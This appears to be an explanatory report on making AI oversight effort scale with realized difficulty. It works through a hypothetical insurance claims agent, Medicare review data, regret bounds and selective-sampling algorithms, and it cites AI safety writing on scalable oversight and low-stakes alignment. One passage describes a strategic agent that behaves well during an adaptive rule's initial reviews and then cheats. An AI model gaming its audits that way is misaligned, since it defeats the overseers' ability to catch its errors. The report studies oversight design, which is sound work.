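# Making oversight effort scale with how hard a task actually turns out to be

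## The problem of matching review to difficulty

Human oversight of an AI system means checking what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Checking usually takes a person's time, and AI systems can produce far more work than people can check, so overseers must decide how much checking each piece of work gets. A cautious overseer can treat every output as potentially disastrous. An overseer can also adjust the checking to how difficult the work turns out to be, checking less after a long stretch of accurate decisions and more after a run of mistakes. Auditors and factory inspectors already do versions of this, learning theorists have proved how much checking it can save in certain settings, and researchers who design debates between AI systems have recently developed a similar approach.

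In this report, *review* is the effort a person or a trusted checker spends to find out whether one output is right. A *label* is the true verdict on an output, which the overseer learns only by reviewing that output. *Realized difficulty* is how hard the work proves to be on the cases that actually arrive, not the hardest cases that could.

### The claims office

Suppose an insurer lets an AI agent decide 100,000 claims a year, and a reviewer can determine the correct decision on any one of them for $200. That price is realistic for medical claims. Medicare, the US public insurer mainly for people aged 65 and over, paid two kinds of contractor an average of $158 and $256 per manual review in 2013 and 2014, according to *Claim Review Programs Could Be Improved with Additional Prepayment Reviews* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Suppose also that an uncaught wrong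 decision costs $4,000, whether the insurer overpaid or a claimant wasn't paid money the policy owed. The $4,000 figure is an assumption, and the arithmetic below depends heavily on it.

If the office does not review a claim, it learns almost nothing about whether the agent got it right. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) studies an abstract version of this problem, in which a forecaster makes a prediction each round and then chooses whether to look at the true outcome. A wrong prediction counts as a loss either way. Customer complaints fill in few of the missing outcomes. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in the insurance marketplaces set up under the US Affordable Care Act, and that insurers upheld 66% of the denials that were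 appealed. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to fewer than ten appeals and perhaps three reversals, with no information about the remaining 990 or so. Overpayments prompt even fewer complaints, since a claimant who received too much has little reason to report it.

The example assumes that a review always finds the truth, but real reviewers disagree. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had three language models, playing cautious, pragmatic and rule-bound people, judge how risky 125 actions by coding agents were. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, though this is only a stand-in for human disagreement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also argues that AI systems make mistakes that a reviewer who looks only at results will not reliably detect. A claim with a written policy and a paper file is close to the best case for review.

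### Three review policies

The *review rate* is the share of outputs that the office reviews, or the probability that it reviews a given one. Whether a single review pays for itself depends on the chance $p$ that the decision is wrong. The review costs $200 and saves $4,000 with probability $p$, so it is worth doing when

$$p \times 4000 > 200, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 5\%.$$

A heavier penalty for missed errors lowers the chance of error at which review becomes worthwhile. Turan set a penalty of 50 units for letting a forbidden action through and 1 unit for stopping a safe one, so stopping an action is worthwhile once the chance that it is forbidden exceeds about 2%. With these penalties, on a deliberately hard set of actions, the policy with the lowest penalty sent almost every action to a human.

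Suppose the claims come in ten types, with 10,000 of each, and the year can be easy or hard. In the easy year the agent gets 2,000 claims wrong, and 1,500 of those mistakes are in a single type, say back injuries. In the hard year it gets 10% wrong in every type. The office can review every claim, review a random 10%, or use an *adaptive rule*, which sets the review rate based on what the office has observed so far. Under the crude adaptive rule used here, the office reviews the first 200 claims of each type. If more than 5% of those are wrong, it reviews all the remaining claims of that type. Otherwise it reviews 1% of them.

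| Policy | Reviews, easy year | Total cost, easy year | Reviews, hard year | Total cost, hard year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | $8.0 million | 0 | $40.0 million |
| Review everything | 100,000 | $20.0 million | 100,000 | $20.0 million |
| Review a random 10% | 10,000 | $9.2 million | 10,000 | $38.0 million |
| Adaptive rule | about 12,700 | $4.5 million | 100,000 | $20.0 million |

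Total cost is the price of the reviews plus $4,000 for every error that slips through. In the easy year, randomly reviewing 10% does worse than no review at all, because each review costs $200 and prevents, on average, $80 of loss. The random reviews do provide an estimate of the error rate. In the hard year the office would learn from that estimate that it was in serious trouble, but a fixed share gives it no way to respond. As one would want, the adaptive rule is cheap in the easy year and as expensive as full review in the hard one.

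It assumes that the first 200 claims of a type resemble the other 9,800. If the agent started to mishandle windscreen claims in June, the office could find out only from its 1% sample, which includes about two windscreen claims a week. A minimum review rate of this kind, which the office keeps however easy the work looks, is an *audit floor*. In the easy year, the floor costs about $176,000 and prevents about $20,000 of losses, so it is a waste if judged only by the errors it catches. The office pays the difference to keep knowing that the easy types are still easy. Even if a tenth of windscreen decisions had become wrong, the office would typically wait over a month to see a wrong one, because it reviews only two a week.

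### Cost per action

*Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to judge AI actions that keep working as the AI becomes very capable. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) focuses on an AI that takes too many actions for people to study each one closely, though they could understand any particular one given enough time. He thinks this case is more central than that of an action too subtle for any human to understand, which is where discussions of scalable oversight often start. When human time is the constraint, better oversight techniques matter because they improve the quality of oversight for a given amount of that time.

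An overseer with many actions to judge must decide how much labour to spend on each one, and that amount will never be close to the whole project's budget. Shlegeris finds it implausible that the first AI systems with transformative effects, which may not be much smarter than people, will take dangerous actions that would go undetected even if the project spent its whole budget examining them. But he finds it very plausible that such actions will go undetected given the attention they actually receive. In practice, there is no difference between an action that is impossible to check and one that would take more than the whole budget to check.

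In the claims office, suppose the review budget is $2 million. With 100,000 claims that is $20 per claim, a tenth of a review. If the agent's low cost tempts the insurer into handling a million claims on the same budget, it is $2. Uniform review costs as much for the millionth claim as for the first, while the appeal of an AI agent is that the millionth decision costs next to nothing to produce. (Software teams that review AI-written code face the same squeeze, and tired reviewers can make it worse.)

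Medicare's contractors processed more than 1.1 billion claims in fiscal year 2023, according to MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by the commission that advises Congress on the programme. At $158 each, reviewing all of them by hand would cost about $174 billion, roughly six times the $28.8 billion in improper payments that the government estimated for fiscal 2025. The $158 figure comes from claims that contractors picked a decade ago, and simple claims would no doubt be cheaper to review, but the cost would have to fall to about $26 per claim before universal review cost less than the errors. Medicare instead runs automated checks on every claim, which catch errors such as a bill for trimming 13 toenails, and GAO put the share that gets a manual review below 1%. To find the overall error rate, reviewers examine a random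 sample of about 37,500 claims, or one in 30,000. The sample is large enough to estimate the rate, 6.55%, but it doesn't identify which of the other claims were wrong.

A fixed budget also leaves open how good each label should be. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* treats this as a microeconomics problem in which the people training a model can buy many rough labels or fewer careful ones. Shlegeris suggests that stronger models may learn more from each example, which might make a few very expensive labels the better purchase. The claims office avoids this choice because it has only one kind of review, at one price.

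Measuring oversight effort per action has a weakness, which a reader raised in the comments on Shlegeris's post by asking what it would mean to understand a single left turn by a maze-solving AI apart from its plan for the whole maze. One reply was that for a maze it is probably enough to judge where the AI ends up and what resources it used to get there. Insurance claims are harder to review because forty claims from one garage can each look fine and still make up a fraud, which a reviewer who opens one file at a time will miss.

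### Five meanings of difficulty

So far, "difficulty" has meant the agent's error rate. Researchers use the word, or a similar term, for at least five quantities, and a rule that tracks one can fail to track another.

Learning theorists often measure difficulty by the errors of the best available rule. Suppose the agent chooses among ten rulebooks during the year. If the best one in hindsight would have got 300 claims wrong, and the agent got 420 wrong, the agent's *regret* is 120. The 300 errors, written $L^*$, measure how hard the year was for anyone restricted to those rulebooks. Gofer and Gilboa (2020), in *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback*, distinguish regret guarantees that depend only on the number of rounds from "first-order" guarantees that depend on the best rule's losses. The difference matters in an easy year. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) points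 out that algorithms built for the worst case typically have regret of the order of the square root of the number of rounds even when the data are easy. For 100,000 claims, that square root is about 316.

The office can see *disagreement among plausible rules* before it reviews anything. All ten rulebooks cover a cracked windscreen, but they split six to four over a slow leak under a bathroom floor. In the method of Castro and colleagues, a label request becomes more likely as the rules, weighted by their past record, get closer to an even split.

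*The margin to a threshold* describes a batch of claims or a whole year's claims. If the insurer has promised to suspend the agent when its error rate exceeds 5%, a couple of hundred reviews will usually be enough to show that a true rate of 1% is below the limit, but it would take tens of thousands to show the same for a true rate of 4.8%.

Another factor is *the fragility of an argument*, or how much of the supporting evidence has to be sound. Suppose an injury claim needs the support of a majority of 99 medical records. The claim is sturdy if 66 records support it and precarious if 50 do, because one false record among the 50 would overturn it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this example, with published papers in place of medical records. A checker can test the sturdy claim by sampling a few records, but has to check all 50 to test the precarious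 one.

The last quantity is *the chance that a reviewer would change the decision*. A reviewer who reopens 1,000 hail-damage claims might reverse three, while one who reopens 1,000 back-injury claims might reverse 150. This chance is the $p$ in the break-even formula, so the office would most like to know it, but it is also the one quantity the office cannot observe without paying for labels. Much of the appeal of the other four is that they can substitute for it or remove the need to know it for each claim.

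Disagreement among the rulebooks can be a poor guide to whether a reviewer would reverse a decision. Suppose that all ten rulebooks copy the same misprinted exclusion for flood damage. They would agree on every flood claim, yet a reviewer would reverse every denial that rests on the misprint. In the bathroom leak claim, the rulebooks disagree because the policy wording is ambiguous, and a reviewer who reads the same wording may confirm whatever the agent decided. Even a high chance of reversal isn't enough to decide which claims to review, because the money at stake differs from claim to claim. Medicare's recovery auditors, private firms that keep a percentage of the overpayments they recover, aimed 78% of their 2013 reviews at inpatient claims, which made up about 30% of improper payments but were worth a lot each.

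### What the office knows, and when

An overseer can base review on the difficulty predicted before the work or the difficulty the work reveals. Prediction takes little effort, but it treats everyone in a category alike. In September 2024 Medicare began extra prepayment checks on newly enrolled hospices in several states because of worrying growth in the sector. By June 2025, MedPAC reports, it had put 668 hospices through medical review and revoked the enrolment of 122, so most of the hospices reviewed stayed enrolled. A Medicare trial with home health agencies relies on revealed difficulty instead. An agency starts with review of all its claims, and after six months of demonstrated compliance it can choose spot checks on 5%. Prediction is harder for AI agents than for hospices, and some of the difficulty will appear only in use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that nobody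 can list in advance all the sequences of actions a flexible agent might take, and that most companies deploying such agents can't afford to test them thoroughly.

Review can also come before the act or after it. A reviewer who checks a claim before payment can stop a wrong one outright, but everybody has to wait. Shlegeris separates two ways in which oversight falls short here: too few labels for the money, or labels that arrive too late. Review after payment removes the wait, but the insurer must then recover what it should not have paid, a process known as "pay and chase". GAO cites a finding that 6 to 9% of the overpayments that Medicare's reviewers identified each year from 2007 to 2010 could not be collected. On a $4,000 overpayment, that is an average loss of $240 to $360, plus the cost of collection, so late review still recovers most of the money. It does much less for a patient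 whose treatment the agent wrongly refused in March and whose file a reviewer opens in September. In both cases the office learns the same thing about the agent from late review, so an adaptive rule can use labels that come too late to help the claimant.

The arithmetic above assumes honest error, meaning that the agent's mistakes do not depend on how the office reviews. Most of Medicare's improper payments fit that description, since 68% come from missing or insufficient paperwork, but some are fraud. A *strategic agent* chooses its behaviour with the review rule in mind. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies how an overseer should audit such agents, using rules that are either fixed in advance or responsive to what the agents report. A strategic agent that had worked out the adaptive rule in the table would behave well for the first 200 claims of each type and then cheat.

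## Learning bounds that shrink when errors are rare

$L^*$, the number of errors the best available rule makes, comes from a branch of learning theory called *prediction with expert advice*. In each of a long series of decisions, a learner sees what $N$ "experts" recommend, decides, and then learns the right answer. The theory assumes nothing about where the cases come from, so its guarantees hold even if an opponent picks every case to make the learner err. In the claims office, the experts are rulebooks. Suppose the office now has 100 of them, and a reviewer labels every claim after the agent has decided it.

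### Following the majority

In the best case, one of the rulebooks never errs, but nobody knows which. The agent can follow the majority of the rulebooks that have made no mistake so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, the office discards the rulebooks that erred, which are at least half of those remaining. The agent therefore makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, however many claims arrive. With 100 rulebooks, it makes at most six, since at most 50 rulebooks remain after one mistake, then 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1. Castro and colleagues point out that this limit is tight when the minority is always right and nearly as large as the majority.

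The method relies on one of the rulebooks being perfect, and usually none is. Even if one is, the office permanently discards it when a reviewer misreads a single policy.

### Exponential weights

The remedy is to trust a rulebook less after each mistake without discarding it. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduce the idea with a gambler who splits his bets among his friends according to how well each has been doing. Their algorithm, Hedge, works like this in the claims office:

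1. Give each rulebook a weight of $1/N$.
2. For each claim, pick a rulebook at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and do what it recommends.
3. When the label arrives, multiply the weight of every rulebook that was wrong by $e^{-\eta}$.
4. Repeat with the next claim.

The random draw in step 2 matters because an opponent who could predict each decision could make every one of them wrong. The number $\eta$, the *learning rate*, sets how harshly the office treats a mistake. Over $T$ claims, the expected regret is at most

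$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{T\eta}{8}.$$

The left-hand term is large when the office is slow to tell good rulebooks from bad, and the right-hand term is large when it overreacts to single claims. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which gives the worst-case bound $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$. For 100,000 claims and 100 rulebooks, the office makes at most about 480 more errors than the best rulebook.

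*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this theorem for losses of any size. With the learning rate adjusted to match, the bound is proportional to the largest loss one decision can cause. At $4,000 an error, 480 errors come to $1.9 million. If a single claim could cost the office $400,000, the bound would be $192 million, even if almost every other claim were small.

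### From the worst case to the easy year

The figure of 480 is the same whether the best rulebook gets 50 claims wrong or 20,000. To get a bound that depends on $L^*$, one can follow the total weight of all the rulebooks through the year. Call it $W_t$ before claim $t$, and let $\ell_t$ be the share of that weight on rulebooks that get claim $t$ wrong. This share is also the agent's chance of error. Those rulebooks keep a fraction $e^{-\eta}$ of their weight, so

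$$W_{t+1} = W_t\left(1 - (1 - e^{-\eta})\,\ell_t\right) \le W_t\, e^{-(1 - e^{-\eta})\,\ell_t},$$

where the inequality uses the fact that $1 - x \le e^{-x}$. The total starts at 1. If $L$ is the agent's expected number of errors over the year, the total at the end is therefore at most $e^{-(1-e^{-\eta})L}$. But it can't be smaller than the weight of the best rulebook alone, which started at $1/N$ and shrank $L^*$ times:

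$$\frac{1}{N}\, e^{-\eta L^*} \le e^{-(1 - e^{-\eta})L}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$L \le \frac{\eta L^* + \ln N}{1 - e^{-\eta}}.$$

The number of claims has dropped out. It remains to choose $\eta$. Write $s = \sqrt{2 \ln N / L^*}$ and set $\eta = \ln(1+s)$. Then $1/(1-e^{-\eta})$ equals $1 + 1/s$, and $\eta/(1-e^{-\eta})$ is at most $1 + s/2$, so

$$L \le L^*\left(1 + \frac{s}{2}\right) + \ln N\left(1 + \frac{1}{s}\right) = L^* + \sqrt{2 L^* \ln N} + \ln N.$$

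This is the first-order bound. It limits the extra errors to about 26 if the best of the 100 rulebooks gets 50 claims wrong, whereas the worst-case bound allows 480.

| Errors of the best rulebook | First-order bound on extra errors | Worst-case bound on extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 480 |
| 50 | 26 | 480 |
| 2,000 | 140 | 480 |
| 20,000 | 434 | 480 |
| 40,000 | 612 | 480 |

The first-order bound is the better of the two when the best rulebook is wrong on less than about a quarter of all claims. Freund and Schapire note that nobody can improve its square-root term by more than a constant factor in general.

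The gain comes partly from the proof and partly from a change in the agent's behaviour. With the worst-case learning rate, about 0.019, a rulebook with ten more errors than the best still has 83% of the best one's weight, so the agent keeps consulting it. With the rate for an easy year, about 0.36, it has 3%. Putting the worst-case rate into the inequality for $L$ gives a limit of 243 extra errors, which is better than 480 but much worse than 26.

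The best learning rate depends on how many errors the best rulebook will have made by December, which the office doesn't know in January. Freund and Schapire assume a prior limit on $L^*$, and a loose limit raises the bound. An office that allows for 500 errors when the best rulebook makes only 50 gets a bound of 72. *Adaptive Hedge* removes the need to guess by adjusting the learning rate as errors come in. It keeps the optimal worst-case guarantee and has much lower regret on easy sequences.

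### Seeing only the result of one's own choice

With a yes-or-no decision, one review is enough to score all 100 rulebooks, because if paying was wrong, refusing was right. The office learns less when the agent settles disputed claims by choosing among five possible offers. If the agent offers $3,000, the office learns whether the claimant accepted, but not whether $2,500 would have been enough. Learning theorists call this a *contextual bandit* problem, in which the learner sees the details of a case, picks one of $K$ actions, and observes the loss from that action only. The experts, or *policies*, are rules that match cases to actions.

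The standard worst-case regret for this problem is of order $\sqrt{TK \ln N}$. In *Open Problem*, Agarwal, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017) asked whether any algorithm could replace $T$ with $L^*$. They also asked for an algorithm that runs efficiently with a very large set of policies, even at the weaker rate of $(L^*)^{2/3}$.

The difficulty comes from actions the learner rarely takes. To estimate losses fairly, the learner divides each loss it sees by the probability with which it chose that action. If it makes an offer 1% of the time and the offer leads to a loss of 1, the estimated loss is 100. These estimates are right on average but erratic, and their variance depends on the losses of every action the learner might still take, including actions the best policy would never take. So estimation errors can be large even when $L^*$ is small. The usual remedy is to stop taking any action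 whose probability falls below some cutoff, but that only reduces regret to $(L^*)^{2/3}$.

Allen-Zhu, Bubeck and Li (2018) got around this problem in *Make the Minority Great Again*. They proved that if rarely chosen actions are accumulating heavy losses, a learner with a higher cutoff would have done noticeably better. They therefore add an artificial expert for each possible cutoff. The learner's ordinary regret guarantee then covers these experts too, so the learner can't do much worse than the best cutoff, which limits how much the rare actions can lose. The regret is of order $\sqrt{K L^* \ln(NT)} + K \ln(NT)$, which settled whether a first-order bound was possible. But the algorithm has to update every policy separately in every round, so it is impractical for large policy sets.

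Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*, gave an efficient algorithm, FastCB, built on a model that predicts the loss of each action. Let $\hat y_b$ be the lowest predicted loss. FastCB tries any other action $a$ with probability

$$p_a = \frac{\hat y_b}{K \hat y_b + \gamma(\hat y_a - \hat y_b)},$$

where $\gamma$ is a tuning constant, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. The amount of experimentation thus follows the predicted difficulty of the case. Take five offers and $\gamma = 100$, and consider an alternative offer whose predicted loss is 0.2 above the best. If the best offer has a predicted loss of 0.2, FastCB tries the alternative about once in 105 cases. If the best offer has a predicted loss of 0.01, it does so about once in 2,000.

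The model must also train on the logarithmic loss, which penalizes wrong predictions near zero much more heavily than the usual squared error does. Foster and Krishnamurthy constructed a problem that has only two candidate models, yet training with squared error fails to achieve a first-order rate on it, even in the simpler setting where the learner sees every loss.

FastCB assumes *realizability*, which means that one of the candidate models correctly predicts the average loss of every action in every context. The constants in its proven bound are also large. With five offers, 100 candidate models and $L^* = 50$, the theorem allows about 15,000 extra losses, so for an office of this size the bound gives the right rate of growth but is too loose to usefully estimate the number of extra losses. On a large set of benchmark problems, FastCB typically beat methods without first-order guarantees,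 and most of the improvement came from the logarithmic loss.

FastCB doesn't strictly answer the efficiency question Agarwal and colleagues posed, because they wanted an algorithm that relies on a routine for finding the best policy on past data, and FastCB relies on prediction instead. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) studies the kind of algorithm they wanted. It improves the regret bound's dependence on $T$ from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, for losses that an opponent fixes in advance. This is a worst-case bound, and it doesn't shrink when errors are rare.

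### Bad rulebooks and bad labels

All these bounds compare the agent's errors with those of the best rulebook. If the best rulebook gets 20,000 claims wrong, the agent can have no regret and still cost the insurer $80 million. The office then needs someone to write better rulebooks, but it can try many of them because the bounds grow slowly with their number. Going from 100 rulebooks to 10,000 only doubles $\ln N$, so if one of the new rulebooks gets just 50 claims wrong, the first-order bound is about 40 extra errors.

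A large $L^*$ can also come from the reviewers. Suppose one rulebook is perfect but reviewers mislabel 2% of claims at random. Its recorded errors number about 2,000, and the first-order bound is 140, exactly as if the claims had been hard and the rulebook wrong on 2,000 of them. In the first case the office should train its reviewers, and in the second it should improve its rulebooks. Nothing in $L^*$ separates the two. (Foster and Krishnamurthy in fact describe problems where the best rule has a small loss as "low noise".)

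*Second-order* bounds partly separate them, because they depend on how much losses vary rather than how large they are. *Second-Order Bounds for [0,1]-Valued Regression via Betting Loss* (Li and Jun, 2025) studies predictions of a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a repair bill that an insurer owes. Suppose reviewers always find hail-damage bills to be exactly half justified. The average label is 0.5, which a first-order bound treats like a coin toss. But the labels don't vary, so in Li and Jun's bound the prediction error shrinks roughly as $1/n$ with the number of examples $n$, instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their method doesn't require the variance in advance, but it is still hard to compute. The gain disappears for right-or-wrong labels, because their average determines their variance.

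*A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014) suits the claims office better. Its bound depends on the gap, on each claim, between the agent's loss and the loss of the rulebook it competes with. Suppose the best rulebook has 50 errors, and reviewers then wrongly reverse 2,000 decisions on which all 100 rulebooks agree. The first-order bound rises from 26 to about 142. The excess-loss bound does not change, because the agent and every rulebook take the same loss on those 2,000 claims. Unfortunately, it also would not change if the reviewers were right and all the rulebooks shared a misprint about flood damage. Wrong labels on claims where the rulebooks disagree still affect the bound.

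### Regret as feedback owed later

Paul Christiano, who has tried to reduce the oversight of advanced AI to simpler problems, brought regret bounds into AI safety. His essay *Low stakes alignment* considers settings where no small number of decisions matters much, so overseers care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than retraining takes. If the cases change, the system does badly until overseers retrain it on new data, but the total harm stays small. Overseers can therefore train the system on the cases that arrive, without anticipating every case that might make it fail.

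Let $\rho$ be the largest loss one decision can cause and $k$ the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from it. Christiano aims for a total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, of order $\rho k \sqrt{T}$. For the claims office, $\rho$ is $4,000, and getting every claim wrong would lose $400 million. Ignoring the unstated constant, the formula gives a smaller loss than that only if $k$ is below $\sqrt{T}$, or about 316 claims, so the office would have to retrain its agent about once a day. The guarantee has also been proved only for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano argues more loosely that something similar should hold for it.

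In a discussion of the wider agenda, a critic raised a problem with relying on such bounds. If a system's regret so far is 1,000 below the proven limit, it could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the bound. Christiano replied that overseers could not feasibly use up this allowance during training, because they would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the system could make. He wanted the bound only for average performance over a long run. The critic then asked whether the system might incur the remaining regret at any time after deployment, when the cases change, and whether the overseers would then have to provide more feedback. Christiano agreed, and added that this is true of any machine learning system.

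In the claims office, suppose the agent makes 100 more errors than the best rulebook in the first half of the year. The worst-case bound still allows 380 more, possibly all in one week in October. The office can reduce that remaining number only by reviewing the new kind of claim, at $200 per review. If it stopped all reviews in July, no regret bound would apply to the second half of the year, because these bounds all assume the learner keeps receiving labels. An easy first half doesn't guarantee a lower total either. $L^*$ covers the whole year, so the first-order bound rises if October is hard for every rulebook. The office knows the worst-case bound of 480 in January but can confirm the first-order bound of 26 only in December.

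The size of the debt depends on how fast people can supply feedback. The critic worried that human feedback might be extremely slow compared with AI systems, forcing developers to either fall behind or continue without it. Christiano was fairly optimistic that people could avoid this bottleneck by breaking questions down until only very simple ones needed a human answer. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives some formal support for using feedback on small pieces. In its model, people can judge only outputs below a certain size, but a learner can still achieve sublinear regret, meaning its average shortfall per round tends to zero.

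*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) includes continued feedback in a plan for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Initial training limits the share of wrong outputs, and further training during use is supposed to keep that share from rising. The plan needs a setting that can tolerate some errors, so the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, and the company resets the data centre after each run of perhaps 12 hours. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument this way. Even a working version would not protect against a single irreversible error, because corrective data would arrive too late.

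### The price of the labels

Hedge keeps the agent's mistakes down but doesn't reduce the number of reviews. It needs the label on every claim, so the office pays the full $20 million even in an easy year. The difference between 480 extra errors and 26 is worth about $1.8 million. If the reviewers reviewed claims before payment, they would correct every error themselves, and the office would have no use for the learner that year.

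The simplest way to save money is to review a random tenth of the claims and let the agent learn only from those. This cuts the review bill to $2 million. The best rulebook then has about five recorded errors, which gives a first-order bound of 11 extra errors on the reviewed claims, or about 114 over the whole year. But reviewing a fixed tenth costs the same whether the rulebooks all agree or are evenly split.

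## Choosing which outputs to have labelled

The office can see how the rulebooks vote before it pays for a review, so it can review disputed claims more often than the rest. Castro and colleagues worked out how much more often. They started from the worst-case regret bound that Hedge achieves with every label, and looked for the lowest review probability that keeps the bound intact. The result is a *selective sampling* algorithm, which handles each claim like this:

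1. Add up the weight of the rulebooks that recommend paying, and call their share of the total weight $x$.
2. Pay with probability $x$, and otherwise refuse.
3. Review the claim with probability $q$, which depends on $x$.
4. After a review, multiply the weight of every rulebook that was wrong by $e^{-\eta/q}$. Without a review, leave the weights alone.

Dividing by $q$ in the last step makes up for the labels the office skips, just as a bandit learner divides by probability to make up for the offers it rarely tries. If the office reviews only 5% of some kind of claim, each error it finds there counts twenty times. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) uses the same kind of correction and notes that the weighted labels also give unbiased error estimates for rules outside the original set. The office could therefore use labels collected in March to estimate the error rate of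 a rulebook written in July.

### From votes to review probabilities

The formula for $q$ is easiest to derive when one rulebook is perfect and the agent follows the majority of those that haven't yet erred. Let $m$ be the minority's share. If the minority is right, the agent gets claims like this one wrong until the office reviews one, which takes $1/q$ claims on average. The review then leaves only a fraction $m$ of the rulebooks, which amounts to $\log_2(1/m)$ halvings. With every label, the agent makes at most one mistake per halving. To match that, the office needs $1/q$ to be no more than $\log_2(1/m)$, so the lowest safe probability is

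$$q = -\frac{1}{\log_2 m}.$$

If the remaining rulebooks all agree, $q$ is zero, because the perfect one is among them. Castro and colleagues prove that the expected number of mistakes is still at most $\log_2 N$, which is about 6.6 for 100 rulebooks.

Without a perfect rulebook, the lowest safe $q$ has no exact formula, but its approximate shape is simple. The worst-case bound, $\ln N/\eta + T\eta/8$, allows $\eta/8$ for every claim. When the learning rate is small, a claim with vote share $x$ and review probability $q$ uses up only about

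$$\frac{\eta\,x(1-x)}{2q}.$$

An evenly split claim that the office is certain to review uses the whole allowance. A lopsided claim would use less, so the office can review it less often and still stay within $\eta/8$. Setting the two quantities equal gives $q = 4x(1-x)$. Castro and colleagues show that a small addition is enough to make this safe at any learning rate:

$$q = \min\left(4x(1-x) + \frac{\eta}{3},\; 1\right).$$

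For 100,000 claims and 100 rulebooks, $\eta$ is about 0.019, which gives these review probabilities:

| Weighted vote | If one rulebook is perfect | In general |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% to 10% | 30% | 37% |
| 99% to 1% | 15% | 4.6% |
| Unanimous | 0% | 0.64% |

The office reviews a 99-to-1 vote more often when it knows that one rulebook is perfect, because the guarantee for that case is much stricter. It allows about seven mistakes in the whole year, while the general guarantee allows 480 more mistakes than the best rulebook makes.

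The $\eta/3$ term alone leads to about 640 reviews a year, at a cost of $128,000, even if the rulebooks never disagree. The office would review about 4,600 claims if every vote were 99 to 1, and about 36,600 if every vote were 90 to 10.

These probabilities are the minimum the office needs to learn which rulebooks to trust. The office also wants to catch errors whenever the chance of one is above its 5% break-even point, and the probabilities aren't designed for that. If the vote shares were accurate probabilities (nothing guarantees that they are), the agent's chance of error would be $2x(1-x)$, which passes 5% once the minority holds about 2.6% of the weight. The algorithm reviews only about one in nine such claims. At these prices the office would want to review far more of them, and it can do so without losing the regret bound, which holds for any $q$ above the minimum.

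### Easy years and impossible years

The number of reviews the algorithm needs in a year depends on how much better the best rulebook is than the others. Castro and colleagues assume that its chance of error on each claim is lower than any other rulebook's by at least $\Delta$. The expected number of reviews is then roughly $\sqrt{T}/\Delta^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Early in the year, the vote may be divided and reviews frequent. After about $1/(\eta\Delta^2)$ claims, the best rulebook holds nearly all the weight, and the review probability is very likely to stay below $4\eta/3$, or 2.6% in the example. In a more general version of the theorem, the best rulebook may start out as the worst, provided it pulls ahead later.

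The theorem's constants are large. With the claims office's numbers, it guarantees fewer than 100,000 reviews only if $\Delta$ is above about 0.55, and no insurer has one rulebook that is wrong 55 percentage points less often than all the others. The algorithm can do much better than the theorem guarantees. Suppose the best rulebook is wrong on 2% of claims and the other 99 are each wrong on 4%, with all errors independent. A typical vote in January is 96 to 4, so the office reviews about 16% of claims. Over roughly the first quarter of the year, most of the weight moves to the best rulebook and reviews become rare. A rough calculation gives about 3,000 reviews for the whole year, or $600,000.

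Castro and colleagues also ran simulations with 50,000 rounds and 225 experts, each applying a different cutoff to a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm requested far fewer labels than there were rounds, and its regret was only slightly higher than when it saw every label. Experts with neighbouring cutoffs disagree on fewer than one case in 200, so $\Delta$ was tiny and the theorem can't explain why so few labels were needed. A more likely explanation is that experts that seldom disagree seldom trigger a label request, even if the algorithm never identifies the best of them.

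In the worst case, however, no algorithm can save much. Castro and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Gábor Lugosi and Gilles Stoltz. For a learner that buys $b$ labels, there is a setting in which the expected regret is at least

$$c\,T\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N-1)}{b}}$$

for some constant $c$. Roughly speaking, $b$ labels are too few to reveal an advantage smaller than $\sqrt{\ln N / b}$. With 10,000 labels and 100 rulebooks, that is about two percentage points, and a rulebook with an undetected advantage of that size would have made about 2,100 fewer errors over the year. To keep regret down to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, the learner has to buy a number of labels proportional to $T$. The best worst-case strategy is then to flip a coin for each claim, with no regard to how the rulebooks vote or how they have done so far.

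The two results are compatible because the lower bound relies on settings where the best rulebook is barely better than the rest. If its advantage is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, about a third of a percentage point here, then $\sqrt{T}/\Delta^2$ is of order $T^{1.5}$, which is far more reviews than there are claims. So the upper bound gives no useful limit in the cases where the lower bound applies. The office doesn't have to know in January whether one rulebook will pull ahead, because $q$ stays high while the rulebooks are close and keep disagreeing, and falls if one does pull ahead.

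A vote can also stay split because reviewers disagree about the cases. Suppose two equally good rulebooks share the weight and disagree about 5,000 of the ambiguous bathroom leaks, which reviewers decide about evenly each way. The review probability starts at 100% and stays high because the labels don't favour either rulebook by much. The office could spend most of $1 million on labels that are nearly useless for choosing between the two.

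### Claims settled by amount

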